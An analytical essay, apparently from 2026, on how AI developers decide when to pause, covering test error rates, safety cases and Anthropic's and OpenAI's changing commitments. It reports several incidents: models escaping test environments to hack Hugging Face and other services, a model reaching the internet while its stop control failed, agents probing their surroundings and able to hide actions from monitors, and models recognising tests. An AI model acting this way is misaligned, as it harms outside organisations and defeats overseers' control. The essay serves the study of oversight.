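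METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it. thezvi thinks nobody could confidently decide that after seeing METR's estimate.

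Outsiders can't settle the argument because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the company's founders said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means the people a coalition most needs to convince are the least likely to see the data.

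### What METR could conclude about misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

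Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

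A year earlier, METR (2025) had agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, also relying partly on that model's limited capabilities. Limited capabilities are a legitimate reason for reassurance, but this reason weakens as models become more capable and disappears at roughly the point where a pause trigger would be most useful.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a more powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

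### What to do with an uncertain result

Suppose 5% of the models at some stage of development are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. About 32% of the 140 flagged models would be dangerous, compared with 5, or 0.6%, of the 860 that pass.

About two-thirds of the alarms are false even though the test is quite good, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. If weak testing cuts the detection rate to 50%, 25 dangerous models pass along with the same 855 safe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 2.8%.

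Whether a developer should pause at a given chance of danger depends on how harmful a missed danger would be compared with a needless pause. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from missing a danger and *N* the harm from a needless pause. If a pause would prevent *M*, it is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which means *p* is greater than *N* / (*N* + *M*). If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a needless pause, the developer should pause whenever the chance of danger exceeds 4.8%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1%.

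| | Test catches 90% of dangerous models | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a fail | 32% | 21% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Pause after a fail if *M* / *N* is above | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Pause even after a pass if *M* / *N* is above | 171 | 34 |

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as pausing needlessly, a developer with the better test can continue if its model passes, but one with the weaker test should pause whatever the result.

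How sensitive the trigger should be also depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a needless pause. Suppose the developer lowers the alarm score so that the better test catches 98% of dangerous models but flags 30% of safe ones. Per 1,000 models, it catches 4 more dangerous ones and needlessly stops 190 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than 47.5 times as much harm as a needless pause. Someone who expects a missed danger to kill thousands of people will find this an easier choice than someone who expects it to cause a few embarrassing incidents.

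Anthropic faces a similar choice with the filters that block dangerous biology questions. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that letting very few dangerous questions through has meant blocking a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.

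A company deciding alone will probably make its trigger too insensitive, because a needless pause would hurt the company itself, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people.

### Is a rough trigger good enough?

A trigger that is wrong two times out of three can still be useful if it first sets off a short hold and an investigation. A needless two-week hold is far less disruptive than a needless six-month halt, so a developer can justify the hold on much weaker evidence. If the developer then runs a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, a second fail raises the chance of danger from 32% to 81%, and a pass brings it back down to 5%.

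But errors in different tests are often related. If a model behaves differently because it recognises tests, it may distort the second test's result in the same way as the first. More investigation doesn't always produce an answer either. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification of Astra in about a month, but METR had 11 weeks of unusually good access to Anthropic's data and still couldn't say which side of the threshold the company was on. The defence therefore works fairly well for hacking but rather badly for automated research, where a developer needs to decide in advance what it will do if the investigation is inconclusive.

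One answer is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Work then stops unless the developer shows that the system is safe, so an inconclusive investigation leads to a pause. Under a rule based on capability scores, work would continue after the same investigation, because a pause requires somebody to show danger.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this form. In the section on misalignment, the company argues for eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a single score.

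But a safety case uses evidence from the same imperfect tests. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Evidence about safeguards can be wrong too. The company disclosed in the same report that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

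A pause rule also has to specify how good a safety case must be. METR's reviewers thought the risk from misalignment was low but the argument for ruling it out was far from adequate. If the rule had required an argument strong enough to rule out misalignment, Anthropic would have had to stop work on models that the reviewers considered low-risk. If it had required only that informed outsiders agree with the conclusion, Anthropic could have continued, largely because its models weren't yet capable enough to do much damage. OpenAI hopes to strengthen its own safety cases with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. This should find more failures than a fixed set of tests, but a search that finds nothing has the same weakness as any other passed test.

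Another option is an incident trigger, which requires a pause after a specified event, such as a model breaking into a real system. Nobody has to estimate whether a test score implies real-world harm, because the model has already done something harmful. But the trigger can't prevent the first incident, and it works only if somebody notices that the incident happened.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because it overlooked some of the tests with internet access. A pause trigger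 based on such incidents would have gone off about seven months after the January case.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A crude first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more carefully. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Almost every flag was a false alarm, which was tolerable because rechecking a transcript takes little effort. But Anthropic had already discovered the January case while preparing transcripts to share with METR. An incident trigger would probably work better if outsiders regularly asked to see the records.

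## Why did companies weaken their promises to pause alone?

Even with good tests, a trigger works only if the company is willing to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to do so on 24 February 2026. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones take the lead, and that one company might never be able to implement the strictest safeguards in Anthropic's policy without help. OpenAI had already added a narrower exception, based on competitors' actions, to its own rules in April 2025.

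### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, set out what would happen if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was the risk of theft.

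Under a separate rule for training, Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining. If the new model became as capable as the one Anthropic couldn't secure, the company would pause training until its security met the standard. Training could then resume even if protections against misuse by customers were unfinished. Anthropic expected stopgaps to make the harsher steps rare.

A footnote also contained an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. GovAI traces this exception to a much narrower one in 2023, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. So the promise to pause was never quite unconditional,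 although a reader could easily have thought it was.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and lists both for each capability threshold.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. A company could complete this plan and still be unable to make that argument.

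Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons but gave up the duty to reach higher standards before going further. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The appendix on competitors contains the two remaining duties to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the appendix commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to a delay.

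If three companies adopted this appendix and reached that level at about the same time without containing the risk, neither duty would apply, because none would have a clear lead or rivals with strong safety measures. All three could continue development while following the appendix exactly. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic, regards the appendix as a signal of the company's intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

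Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the general promise. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold for dramatic acceleration isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Both duties to delay depend on the automated-research threshold, so this change makes them less likely to apply.

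### Why Anthropic changed it then

Anthropic wasn't facing an immediate pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, though it admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. If the model had been able to do that work, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had already introduced, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

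The main problem was the next set of thresholds, which seemed to call for protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose. It also blamed the change on a political climate in which governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

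### How other exceptions for competitors compare

OpenAI loosened its rules earlier and in a different way. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 framework, it can release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

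The same revision introduced OpenAI's exception for competitors. The table compares it with Anthropic's successive rules.

| | What a rival must have done | What the company must establish | What it must disclose or do | How far it can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Created an extreme emergency, for example through reckless scaling | That AI would help in the defence, in the example given | Not specified | Loosen its restrictions |
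| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | That its own added risk would be small | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No minimum |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | That the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk | Announce the change and share evidence | Must stay more protective than the rival |
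| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing, because the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Why the benefits justify the risk | Publish its reasoning; get approval from the board and the trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the case | Must keep its ASL-3 protections |

OpenAI's exception is the most demanding of these. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic's old footnote could apply to a rival that was only on course to do so. But the minimum safeguards OpenAI must keep depend on the rival's. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI can remove most of its own and still be more protective.

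OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A dangerous release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look adequate, and OpenAI would not have to make a special announcement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

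### Does stopping alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the total risk from all developers could be higher than if it had continued. The companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

To see when this argument holds, suppose four companies are each building a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 14.3%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other three above 6.6%.

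A pause backfires more easily if the company that stops was the careful one, because stopping removes less risk and a small increase in the risk from its rivals is enough to cancel the benefit. If its model had only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk before the pause is 16.0%, and the pause backfires once the risk from each rival rises above about 5.6%.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protections, so one company's pause does little to prevent misuse once a poorly guarded equivalent is available. But a misaligned model can do harm from inside the company that built it, and the company can remove that source of risk by not building the model.

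The argument also assumes that rivals are less careful. When Anthropic changed its policy, it said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI counts eleven other companies with broadly similar safety frameworks, though a framework is weak evidence of how a company will behave. How careful a company is also depends on what it does under pressure. If Anthropic drops a precaution to keep up with a careless rival, it has less reason to think its lead makes the world safer.

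It is unclear whether rivals would follow if one company stopped. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one. That shows some willingness to imitate a competitor, though publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work. OpenAI's brief halt in August 2026 is a better sign that a rival might sometimes stop, although OpenAI was reacting to its own problems.

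Finally, the argument holds only if a pause wouldn't persuade enough people to make up for the lost lead. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky accepts that this could be true in some circumstances, but in the political climate of early 2026 he thought a company that paused would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to call the race a draw is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead.

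I.M.J. McInnis, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic helps create this political climate. If competition is forcing the company to abandon useful precautions, McInnis thinks its leaders should say so loudly and say that a pause is possible and desirable. GovAI argues more mildly that a company that believes the problem is collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did plan to publish proposals for rules that become stricter as risks increase, which is useful but sends a much weaker signal than pausing would.

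### The people who relied on the promise

Many people had understood the policy as a firm commitment. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. In an earlier online discussion, someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and that the commenter couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

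Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, says Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they should have, and that the policy played some role in recruitment. He disagrees about regulation, because he thinks the point of trying out commitments voluntarily was to help governments turn the ones that worked into law.

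Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something tested to copy, and create agreement about risks. His earlier writing recommended escape clauses, and even Habryka calls him consistent on this. But his consistency doesn't show what Anthropic led other people to believe. Karnofsky wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, which nearly concedes the complaint.

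California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and GovAI says the companies' own policies were a foundation for these rules. A legal duty to publish a framework does little to force a pause if the company can remove the pause from it. But Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so the February change didn't automatically weaken those.

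Most of these critics think a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when it has good reasons. They weren't asking Anthropic to keep the promise no matter what. thezvi thinks it was right to admit openly that it wouldn't, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. According to thezvi, the prospect of public anger enforced the promise. If people treat that anger as a reason to stop making promises, as he thinks Karnofsky does, nothing is left to enforce the next one.

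### A promise that gives way to competition

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the point of a commitment is to be reliable when conditions are unfavourable. A developer needs a rule to make it pause mainly when a rival is about to overtake it, since a developer that is far ahead has time to pause anyway. An exception for competitors removes the protection when it is most needed.

GovAI replies that the promise offered no real protection, since its researchers already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks,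 because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report.

Companies had options between an unlimited promise and none. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. The company could presumably also have promised a pause of a fixed length, which would have limited the cost and given its competitors time to respond. Karnofsky opposes committing to pauses because he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when one would be wise. His objection is serious for a halt of unlimited length, but weaker for a few weeks of investigation.

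Chris Painter of METR saw a different danger in giving up fixed thresholds, which was that risk might rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's regular risk reports are meant to make such a rise visible, but the company writes them itself and has to bring in outside reviewers only in limited circumstances.

The reasoning behind the change is also easy to copy. Any company can believe that it is more careful than its competitors and that stopping would only help those competitors. If every company believes this, they all continue, and each can cite the others as its reason. thezvi expects "you should see the other guys" to become a nearly universal excuse. GovAI worries that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will also weaken their promises, without adding the same transparency. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the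 company is committed to doing at least as well as its competitors if all of them are openly doing the right thing, but this commitment helps only after the others have acted.

### What the old promise achieved

The old policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company developed better filters for dangerous questions about weapons, and it introduced the full set of protections in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to misuse without a very similar policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he considers the effect on security more mixed.

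The promise to pause never faced the same test, because Anthropic changed the rule before it had to choose between obeying it and breaking it. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force Anthropic to stop, but after the rewrite, a prediction market put the chance at about 0%. The episode is strong evidence against relying on a company to stop alone for years, but little evidence about whether one would stop for a few weeks to fix a definite problem.

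It also exposed a weakness in these promises, which is that the companies that make them can change them. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and he cites the year it took as evidence that Anthropic couldn't revise its policy on a whim. But under both the old and new rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy.

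## What have companies done when danger appeared?

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reached danger thresholds without stopping anything. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training that summer because its models had hacked another company, and it stopped again in September. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed a large training run, although it said no incident had prompted the decision.

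| Date | Developer | What prompted action | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biology tests that couldn't rule out danger | Nothing | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology tests that couldn't rule out danger | Nothing | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Failures during use by staff | Staff access to one model | Until new safeguards were ready |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
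| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's results in hacking tests | Astra's release, and work on it that fell short of new security rules | About four weeks until release |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | A model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers' judgement | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |
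| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | The company's judgement | The next pretraining run and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the run |

### Thresholds that brought safeguards but no halt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Through testing, the company had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. The new filters and security were ready on the day of release, so Anthropic did not need to stop training.

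OpenAI did much the same with its High threshold for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), the company was planning as though any new model could pose a High risk. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in hacking.

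A rule about safeguards should work this way at the lower level, because a company that sees the threshold coming can build the protections in time. These protections required only some engineering work and the refusal of some harmless questions, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to stop.

In July 2026, OpenAI suspended staff access to its model for very long tasks. Before restoring access, it turned the failures staff had seen into new tests, improved the model's training for long tasks, began monitoring the whole course of the model's work, and gave users more control over it. The halt affected one model and had a clear end because the company knew what had gone wrong.

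### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) doesn't name. They were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

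One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an unreleased research model, was mainly responsible for the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found that its training might have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

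OpenAI immediately stopped all frontier-model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, including some training for Astra, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

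The finding that Astra might be at the Critical level came while OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to tell which caused the training pause. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August gives both as reasons, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said its changes were not solely a response to the breach. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as following the breach. Fortune (2026) attributes the pause to the breach, and says the further security restrictions were due to Astra's test results. The breach therefore probably caused the pause, and the finding about Astra probably led to the further restrictions on that model.

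During the pause, OpenAI isolated jobs that run untrusted code and redesigned its network so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to give a model internet access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had focused on internal use and its largest reinforcement learning runs and left out some other work with tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and it will keep using that extra computation long after the pause.

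OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July to see whether the new monitoring would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew about the attack, and the next escape might look different.

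OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a sum.

### Astra at the Critical threshold

Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development after only a few days of testing led to the "cannot rule out" finding of 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

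The company paused work that fell short of its new security requirements, began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and offered the model to government agencies and outside safety organisations for testing. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first, which minimised delays to the research that the pause was meant to make time for.

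On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. These results, together with the working attacks on a browser and an operating system, led OpenAI to confirm the classification.

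In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its argument covered two dangers:

- **Criminals might use the model.** In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and a team that responds to newly found weaknesses. At first it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.
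- **The model might attack something on its own initiative.** OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could break into the surrounding systems when it should have been solving a difficult task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried. This is good evidence of improvement, but models sometimes recognise tests, so a score of zero doesn't establish that Astra would never do it in real use.

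OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later, about four weeks after its first warning. The UK AI Security Institute's test in December supported the Critical rating, but it couldn't show that the release was safe because the safeguards were switched off for the test.

OpenAI's rule tied a halt in development to the Critical level, but the formal classification didn't stop any work. OpenAI had imposed its restrictions while the result was still uncertain. By the time it announced the classification, it had safeguards it considered sufficient, and it had restarted its largest run four days earlier. A supporter of the rule can reasonably say that a safety buffer should work this way, because the company acted before it was sure. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the standard, which it was still writing.

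### The second pause, and how OpenAI restarted

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used an error in a network setting to get limited access to the internet and reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the control for stopping the model didn't work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

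The public first heard about OpenAI's pause amid other embarrassing news. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites and noted that it was the company's second in three months. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape.

OpenAI's response was broader than in the summer. For 11 days, it paused training, evaluation and internal use of all its most capable models. This went well beyond the 30-minute rule it had announced in August, which required staff to pause only the activity that had caused an alarm.

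OpenAI also learned that its summer repairs had been inadequate. After the July attack, it had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, but had kept some for measurements, records and logins. It now used a lot of computing power to have teams of AI agents attack these systems, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services. Some agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet.

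The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming work on 1 October. The company said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from the monitors, which is a lower standard than proof that they couldn't escape. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online.

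OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of isolation around the company's training systems and says that its strongest models continually look for ways through them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the document, describes a central "Control Room" that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the system that runs the models, which directly addresses the September failure because stopping a research job no longer depends on that job having a working shutdown mechanism.

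The restart was less convincing, partly because OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitors' view. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

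The company also had no finished standard for restarting. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered initial guidelines. A company can sensibly end a pause before it finishes writing the rules for ending one, but outsiders then have little to check the decision against.

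On the same day, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers worried that its greater persistence in completing tasks might lead it to do things it wasn't allowed to do. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said that the model didn't quite meet the bar, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it may have partly wanted good publicity. But the company did give up a release, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, seven weeks later.

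### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier models by at least six weeks and pause the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors.

The company had stopped work before. Hindustan Times reported that its stock market filing disclosed a month-long training pause and security failures. In the autumn, Anthropic also temporarily suspended tests that gave its models internet access, after finding that they had taken unauthorised actions on real websites. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had made the November decision independently of any safety incident.

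Anthropic's written policy did not require the decision either, because the company had judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its threshold for automated research.

Amodei explains the delay by a general judgement that AI is surpassing people in one area after another and that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He also presents Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants governments to put into law. He says the company would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

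A delay of this kind can start before anything has gone wrong, which is an advantage over waiting for an incident. Its weakness is that no specific fault has been identified, so there is no repair that would end it. After the six-week minimum, the company has to decide again whether it has done enough.

The release pause probably did Anthropic little harm at first, because the company had launched its newest models earlier that month. The pause also does little to reduce risks inside the company. According to Exame, Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't eliminate the danger.

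The 14-day wait addresses internal risk, because a misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. The wait matters more when progress is fast. If Anthropic produced a new model every six months, the wait would take up about 8 percent of each model's time as the company's best research assistant. With a new model every two months, it would take up about 23 percent. Research would slow by less than these figures, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

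Two weeks is long enough for testers to find faults that appear quickly, but some questions take longer to answer. METR studied Anthropic's research pace for 11 weeks, and the results were inconclusive.

### What the other developers did

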